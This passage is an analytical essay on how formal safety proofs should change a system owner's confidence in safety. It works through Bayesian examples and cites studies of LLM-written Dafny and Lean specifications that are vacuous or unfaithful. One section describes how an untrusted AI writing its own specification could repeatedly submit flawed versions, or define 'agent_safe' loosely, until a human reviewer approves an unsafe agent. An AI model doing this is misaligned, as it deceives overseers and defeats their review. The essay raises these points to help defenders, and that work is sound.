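The choice can greatly affect a safety guarantee. Suppose the first owner, who started with P(A) = 0.9 and P(S) = 0.05, learns that the system is 99.9% likely to be safe if the assumptions hold.

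| Rule | P(A) after | P(S) after |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise relative entropy | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Minimise the reversed measure | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first rule gives almost the same result as an outright proof. With the second, the owner's confidence in safety ends up much higher than the 0.34 that an outright proof would give her, even though the guarantee is slightly weaker. This jump is hard to justify. Eva and colleagues partly avoid it by also requiring that her credence in A fall if she initially thought S unlikely, but they don't specify by how much.

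Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, see no reason to treat conditionals that are certain differently from those that are nearly certain. They also give a counterexample to the added requirement, in which Bob expects his friend Laura to do a rain dance tomorrow and someone tells him that if it is sunny, she will do one. Under the requirement, Bob should become more confident that it will be sunny, which is absurd.

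### When the assumptions should keep their credibility

Learning a conditional, even one that holds without exception, isn't always a reason to doubt its "if" part. Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn give the example of Sarah, who plans to have drinks with her sister at a hotel. Her sister finds out that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that they can't have drinks if it rains. If Sarah simply ruled out "rain and drinks", she would think rain less likely, but news about a wedding shouldn't change her forecast.

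Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah learns both the conditional and that something unrelated to the weather will prevent them from sitting indoors. If she updates on both, the probability of rain stays the same. They treat another of Douven's examples in the same way. Harry sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit, then hears that her father will take her skiing if she has passed an exam. He becomes more confident that she passed, but because of the outfit, not the conditional. *Learning conditionals* also defends ordinary updating against Justin Khoo's newer rule by appealing to the norms that govern what people assert and believe.

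Sarah's case resembles a common way of learning that a system is safe. Suppose the owner is 90% confident that the seller will respect the 5-unit cap on fees, but only 5% confident that the account is safe, because she doubts that the guard allows for fees at all. An engineer then shows her that the guard reserves 5 units for every fee, and proves that the account is safe if the seller respects the cap. The guard's design is not evidence about the seller's honesty, so she remains 90% confident that the seller will respect the cap. If the cap is the only assumption in doubt, her confidence that the account is safe rises to at least 90%.

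Now suppose she already knew how the guard works, and gave safety a probability of only 0.05 because 19 of 20 similar accounts had overspent. She then learns from the proof that two of her beliefs about the account conflict, but she learns nothing new about the design. She should doubt the assumptions far more than she did before.

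## How a safety proof can lower confidence in safety

A safety proof can lower confidence in a system's safety because the system's owner learns more than the statement "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe." Under the updating rule in the previous section, learning that conditional alone cannot lower confidence, because it only removes a case in which the system is unsafe. In practice, the owner also learns which team or AI model wrote the particular proof, how long the work took, and that a checker accepted the result. These facts are evidence too, and they can outweigh the conditional.

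### When finding a proof counts against safety

Let E be the event that this proof, from this source, turned up and the checker accepted it. By Bayes' rule, the odds on safety, S, change as follows:

new odds on S = old odds on S × P(E | S) / P(E | ¬S)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. The proof lowers the owner's confidence in safety exactly when this ratio is below 1, meaning that such a proof was more likely to appear for an unsafe system than for a safe one.

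The owner in the previous section gave the assumptions and safety a credence of 0.9 each. Her credence was 0.81 that the system is safe and the assumptions hold, 0.09 that it is safe but an assumption fails, and 0.01 that it is unsafe and an assumption fails. The proof rules out the fourth case, in which the assumptions hold but the system is unsafe. Suppose a proof is 20 times as likely to appear when the system is unsafe and an assumption fails as in either safe case, perhaps because careless teams make false assumptions and finish quickly. Her credence in safety then falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 20 × 0.01), or about 0.82. It falls only if the multiple exceeds 10, because ruling out the fourth case raises it.

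A ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence is worthless. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds a check to a program that a list's length is at least 0. Every list passes this check, whether the program is right or wrong.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) uses measures of this kind to weigh the evidence in a safety case. One of them, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, is P(E | S) minus P(E | ¬S), divided by their sum. It is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence. For the careless team's proof, it is −1/3.

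### A proof that came too easily

Suppose an AI model drafts the specification for a new payment system, and engineers have already tested the system against it. The system's owner gives a probability of 0.8 that the specification is good and 0.2 that it is vacuous (all numbers here are invented). Given the test results, her credence that the system is safe should be 0.95 if the specification is good, but only 0.5 if it is vacuous, because the tests then checked nothing that matters. Her overall credence in safety is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

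A prover now finds a proof at once. The owner expected a good specification to take weeks, so she gives this event a probability of 0.02 if the specification is good and 0.9 if it is vacuous. The probability that the specification is good falls to

0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

Even if the proof makes safety certain under a good specification, her credence in safety is now only 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.5, or about 0.54.

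Her credence falls because the earlier tests relied on the same specification, and the quick proof casts doubt on what they showed. If the 0.95 had come from bank statements instead, it would not have depended on the specification, and a vacuous proof would have left it unchanged.

The same theorem would have been reassuring if the proof had taken weeks of work. Suppose the probability of getting a proof after weeks of work is 0.5 if the specification is good and 0.05 if it is vacuous. The owner's credence in safety would then rise to about 0.99.

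A quick proof becomes a less useful warning sign as provers improve. If a strong model had a 0.8 chance of immediately proving a good specification, an immediate proof would raise her credence slightly, to 0.89. She would do better to run the vacuity checks described earlier than to time the prover.

### What AI-written proofs are worth in practice

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at a set of short programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what the output must be. The verifier had proved other properties of these programs, such as termination, but not that they give the right answer.

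The result shows that a figure like "99.1% verified" can provide almost no evidence of correctness. It doesn't show what Claude would do if asked for a full specification, because the example in the prompt also had no postcondition and the model may have copied its format.

A stricter method requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified programs in one set of problems and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Some failures may come from translating the programs into another language or from faulty tests. Others may come from weak specifications. For example, one specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the output be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

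Calculating a likelihood ratio requires testing incorrect programs too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs from programming contests. They gave a language model each program and its written requirement, without saying whether the program was correct. The model wrote a specification, and a verifier tried to prove that the program met it. The last two columns of the table apply the results to someone who starts with a credence of 0.9 that a program is correct.

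| Model | Correct programs verified | Incorrect programs verified | Likelihood ratio | Credence after success | Credence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 6.9 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 1.6 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Every ratio is above 1, so on average a proof in this study was evidence that the program was correct, though only slight evidence with the weakest model. In one exception, among programs with nested loops, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications led to proofs for 4 of the 307 incorrect programs and none of the 172 correct ones. A proof there was evidence that the program was incorrect, but with only four cases, this could easily be chance.

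Most of the false successes, including 27 of GPT-5.5's 33, came from specifications that described the faulty program's behaviour instead of the required behaviour. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge programs by reasoning in ordinary language, without a formal proof. On 557 of the programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of about 14. For these small programs, an informal judgement was better evidence of correctness than a formal proof of a specification the model had written.

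### Proofs written by an untrusted AI

None of these models had any evident reason to deceive anyone. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to protect people even from an AI that has such a reason. They write that people can check a proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that produced it, meaning whatever its aims. People can check the derivation this way, unless a hostile AI can exploit a fault in the checker like those found in Lean.

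Suppose an owner has a credence of 0.9 that an agent is safe, and independent engineers have fixed the specification and the models. If the agent is safe, an AI system has a 0.3 chance of finding a proof. If the agent is unsafe, the checker can accept a proof only because of an undetected gap or fault, which has a probability of 0.01. An accepted proof then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.01 = 30 and raises her credence to 0.996.

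Now suppose the AI also writes the specification, and the human reviewer who must approve it misses one flawed specification in 20. An AI trying to get an unsafe agent approved can keep submitting flawed versions that it can already prove. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. With the chance of an honest proof still at 0.3, the likelihood ratio is now about 0.47, and an accepted proof lowers the owner's credence from 0.9 to 0.81. The reviewer might become suspicious after several flawed drafts, but an AI that can predict which flaw he will miss needs to submit only one draft.

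The same applies if the AI chooses the system model or the world model. The AI could leave out the second payment card, and every step of the proof would still be valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this. They want humans to keep control of specifications, "assisted by AGI" to make sure nothing desirable is missing, and they would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. AI help with the specification is safest if the AI may only add requirements to a human-written list, because added requirements can't weaken the specification, while added assumptions or rewritten definitions can.

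They also argue that a deceiver can easily fake evidence, so only mathematical proof is absolutely trustworthy. But the owner of a system rarely reads the proof. She sees that a checker accepted a theorem called something like `agent_safe`, and an AI that wrote the definition of `agent_safe` can fake that evidence too, by choosing a definition that an unsafe system satisfies.

A proof can establish something other than the intended claim even when nobody is being deceptive. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that an AI system called Aristotle had written a Lean proof of one of Paul Erdős's open problems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the published problem was vague and that nobody was sure the proof settled the version Erdős had intended. Aristotle produced another formal proof two days later, and mathematicians came to regard the problem as solved.

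*LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, reports that Google DeepMind graded 200 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". A complete Lean proof, which the paper suggests would solve this problem, rules out faulty arguments but not correct answers to questions that Erdős did not ask.

### When tests and a proof undermine each other

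Littlewood and Wright showed in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007) that a favorable result from either testing or a proof can reduce the confidence that came from the other. Engineers usually expect the two to reinforce each other. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), for example, treats them as evidence that independently increases confidence in a system's fitness for use.

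In one model, an expert has to judge whether a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. She doesn't know whether the specification used for verification is correct, or whether the test oracle, which decides if the system passed each test, is correct. The model's two pessimistic assumptions are that any system passes verification against an incorrect specification, and that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure.

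In one example, the expert starts with 99.97% confidence in the system. Engineers then verify it successfully, and her confidence falls to 77%. The calculation runs as follows:

1. She gives only a 0.00028 probability to the specification being incorrect, but if it is, she expects the system to be unreliable.
2. She is confident that the system is good enough, but gives it only about a 0.0014 chance of being perfect. Verification against a correct specification rarely passes an imperfect system, so she gives success a probability of only about 0.00096 if the specification is correct.
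3. If the specification is incorrect, success is certain, which makes it about 1,050 times as likely.
4. When verification succeeds, the probability that the specification is incorrect therefore rises from 0.00028 to about 0.23.

This is a variant of the easy proof. The expert never expected the system to be flawless, so when engineers apparently proved that it was, she doubted the specification.

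Test results can have the same effect. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced the expert's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. Her beliefs about a typical system implied about seven failures in that many tests, so when the tests showed none, she suspected that the oracle was missing them.

A third example combines the two kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the system | Probability that the specification is incorrect |
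|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 | 0.0003 |
| Successful verification | 0.9659 | 0.0385 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| Both | 0.9671 | 0.0373 |

If this expert has no test results, verification raises her confidence in a system she was unsure about. After the tests, she has almost no doubt left for verification to remove, but it still makes her doubt the specification. As a result, her doubt about the system is almost 90 times larger than with the tests alone.

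Littlewood and Wright found these examples by searching for suitable numbers, and they admit that some of the expert's beliefs look unrealistic. They take no position on whether real experts would face the problem. In a less extreme example, either tests or verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together reduce it to 0.045, much as engineers would expect.

The assumption that an incorrect specification lets everything through is also too strong. An incorrect specification can require something the program doesn't do, and verification then fails. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the researchers classified 189 of the specifications GPT-5.5 wrote for incorrect programs as unfaithful to the requirement, and only 33 of these (17%) led to a proof. If the same rate applied in the first example, the expert's confidence would fall from 99.97% to about 95% instead of 77%. This is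 only a rough guide to how much the assumption matters, because contest programs are very different from a reactor's protection system. The expert's confidence would fall if incorrect specifications passed more than about once in 1,000 times.

In this model, a clean test result can never lower confidence that a system is perfect. A perfect system passes every test, so a clean result is at least as likely from a perfect system as from an imperfect one. Passing verification can still lower that confidence, because in the model a perfect system can fail verification, while any system passes if the specification is incorrect.

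### Doubt that spreads to another system

The surprising proof in the previous section raised the sceptical owner's credence in that system's safety from 0.05 to 0.34, but it lowered her credence in the assumptions, A, from 0.9 to 0.31. She may own other systems that also depend on A.

Suppose A is a description of how a bank processes payments, and the safety proof for a second account also relies on A. Suppose too that the second account is safe with probability 0.99 if A is true and 0.5 if A is false. Before the proof about the first account, her credence that the second was safe was 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.94. After that proof, it is 0.31 × 0.99 + 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.65. Nobody has changed the second account or found anything wrong with it. Her credence in its safety fell only because the new proof made her less confident in A.

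The more systems share an assumption, the more a surprising result about one of them can lower overall confidence in safety. Suppose someone owns ten accounts like the second. All ten rely on A, so they aren't independent. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that all ten are safe is about 0.28, nearly all of it from the case in which A is true. Multiplying their separate probabilities, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* does for independent claims, would give only 0.65¹⁰, or about 0.01.

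The owner can therefore ask the bank whether its description is right, rather than inspect ten accounts. If the description is right, her credence in each account rises to 0.99.

### What a failed attempt shows

Tegmark and Omohundro write that "absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence", and that a proof is. The first claim is a sensible warning against relying on a few tests, but it is wrong as a rule about probability. If finding evidence of risk would lower your confidence in safety, looking for it and finding none must raise that confidence at least a little. For the same reason, if a successful proof would raise your confidence, a failed attempt must lower it.

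This follows because today's credence is the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is:

P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + P(¬E) × P(S | ¬E)

If one of two possible results would raise your confidence, the other must lower it. The fall after a failure equals the rise after a success multiplied by P(E)/P(¬E), where E is success. A failure therefore lowers your confidence only a little if you fully expected it, but a lot if it surprises you.

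Take the owner with a credence of 0.9 and a specification that independent engineers have fixed. As before, the chance of an accepted proof is 0.01 if the agent is unsafe. The table compares a weak and a strong prover, with invented numbers:

| Chance of finding a proof if the agent is safe | Credence after success | Credence after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.996 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.31 |

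A stronger prover adds little to what we learn from a successful proof, but it makes a failed attempt alarming. Until recently, failure usually meant that people had run out of time or patience. If AI models become able to prove nearly every true claim of a certain kind, a claim of that kind that they can't prove is probably false.

The models that Wang and colleagues tested are far below that level. With GPT-5.5 writing the specifications, three quarters of the correct programs failed verification, so a failure lowers a credence of 0.9 only to 0.87. One of these programs counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that starts as a single cell and grows by adding every neighbouring cell. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given the requirement, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that defined the figure step by step, as the requirement does. The verifier failed because it couldn't do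 the short induction that connects the steps to the formula. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 wrote a worse specification that copied the program's formula, and the verifier succeeded at once.

Sometimes a failed attempt at a proof should raise confidence in safety. Given the chances of an immediate proof and a slow one in the payment-system example, the attempt has a 0.48 chance of failing if the specification is good and a 0.05 chance if it is vacuous. Failure is therefore strong evidence that the specification is not vacuous, and it raises the owner's credence in safety from 0.86 to 0.89. If she hears only that the checker has accepted a proof, and not how long it took, her credence falls to 0.84.

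The owner can make these calculations only if she knows about the failures. A developer who publishes only successful proofs hides them, and one who tries ten specifications and publishes the one that worked also hides that the other nine were tried. If the owner knows that a developer with the strong prover always attempts a proof and announces every success, she should treat continued silence as a failure and lower her credence from 0.9 to 0.31.
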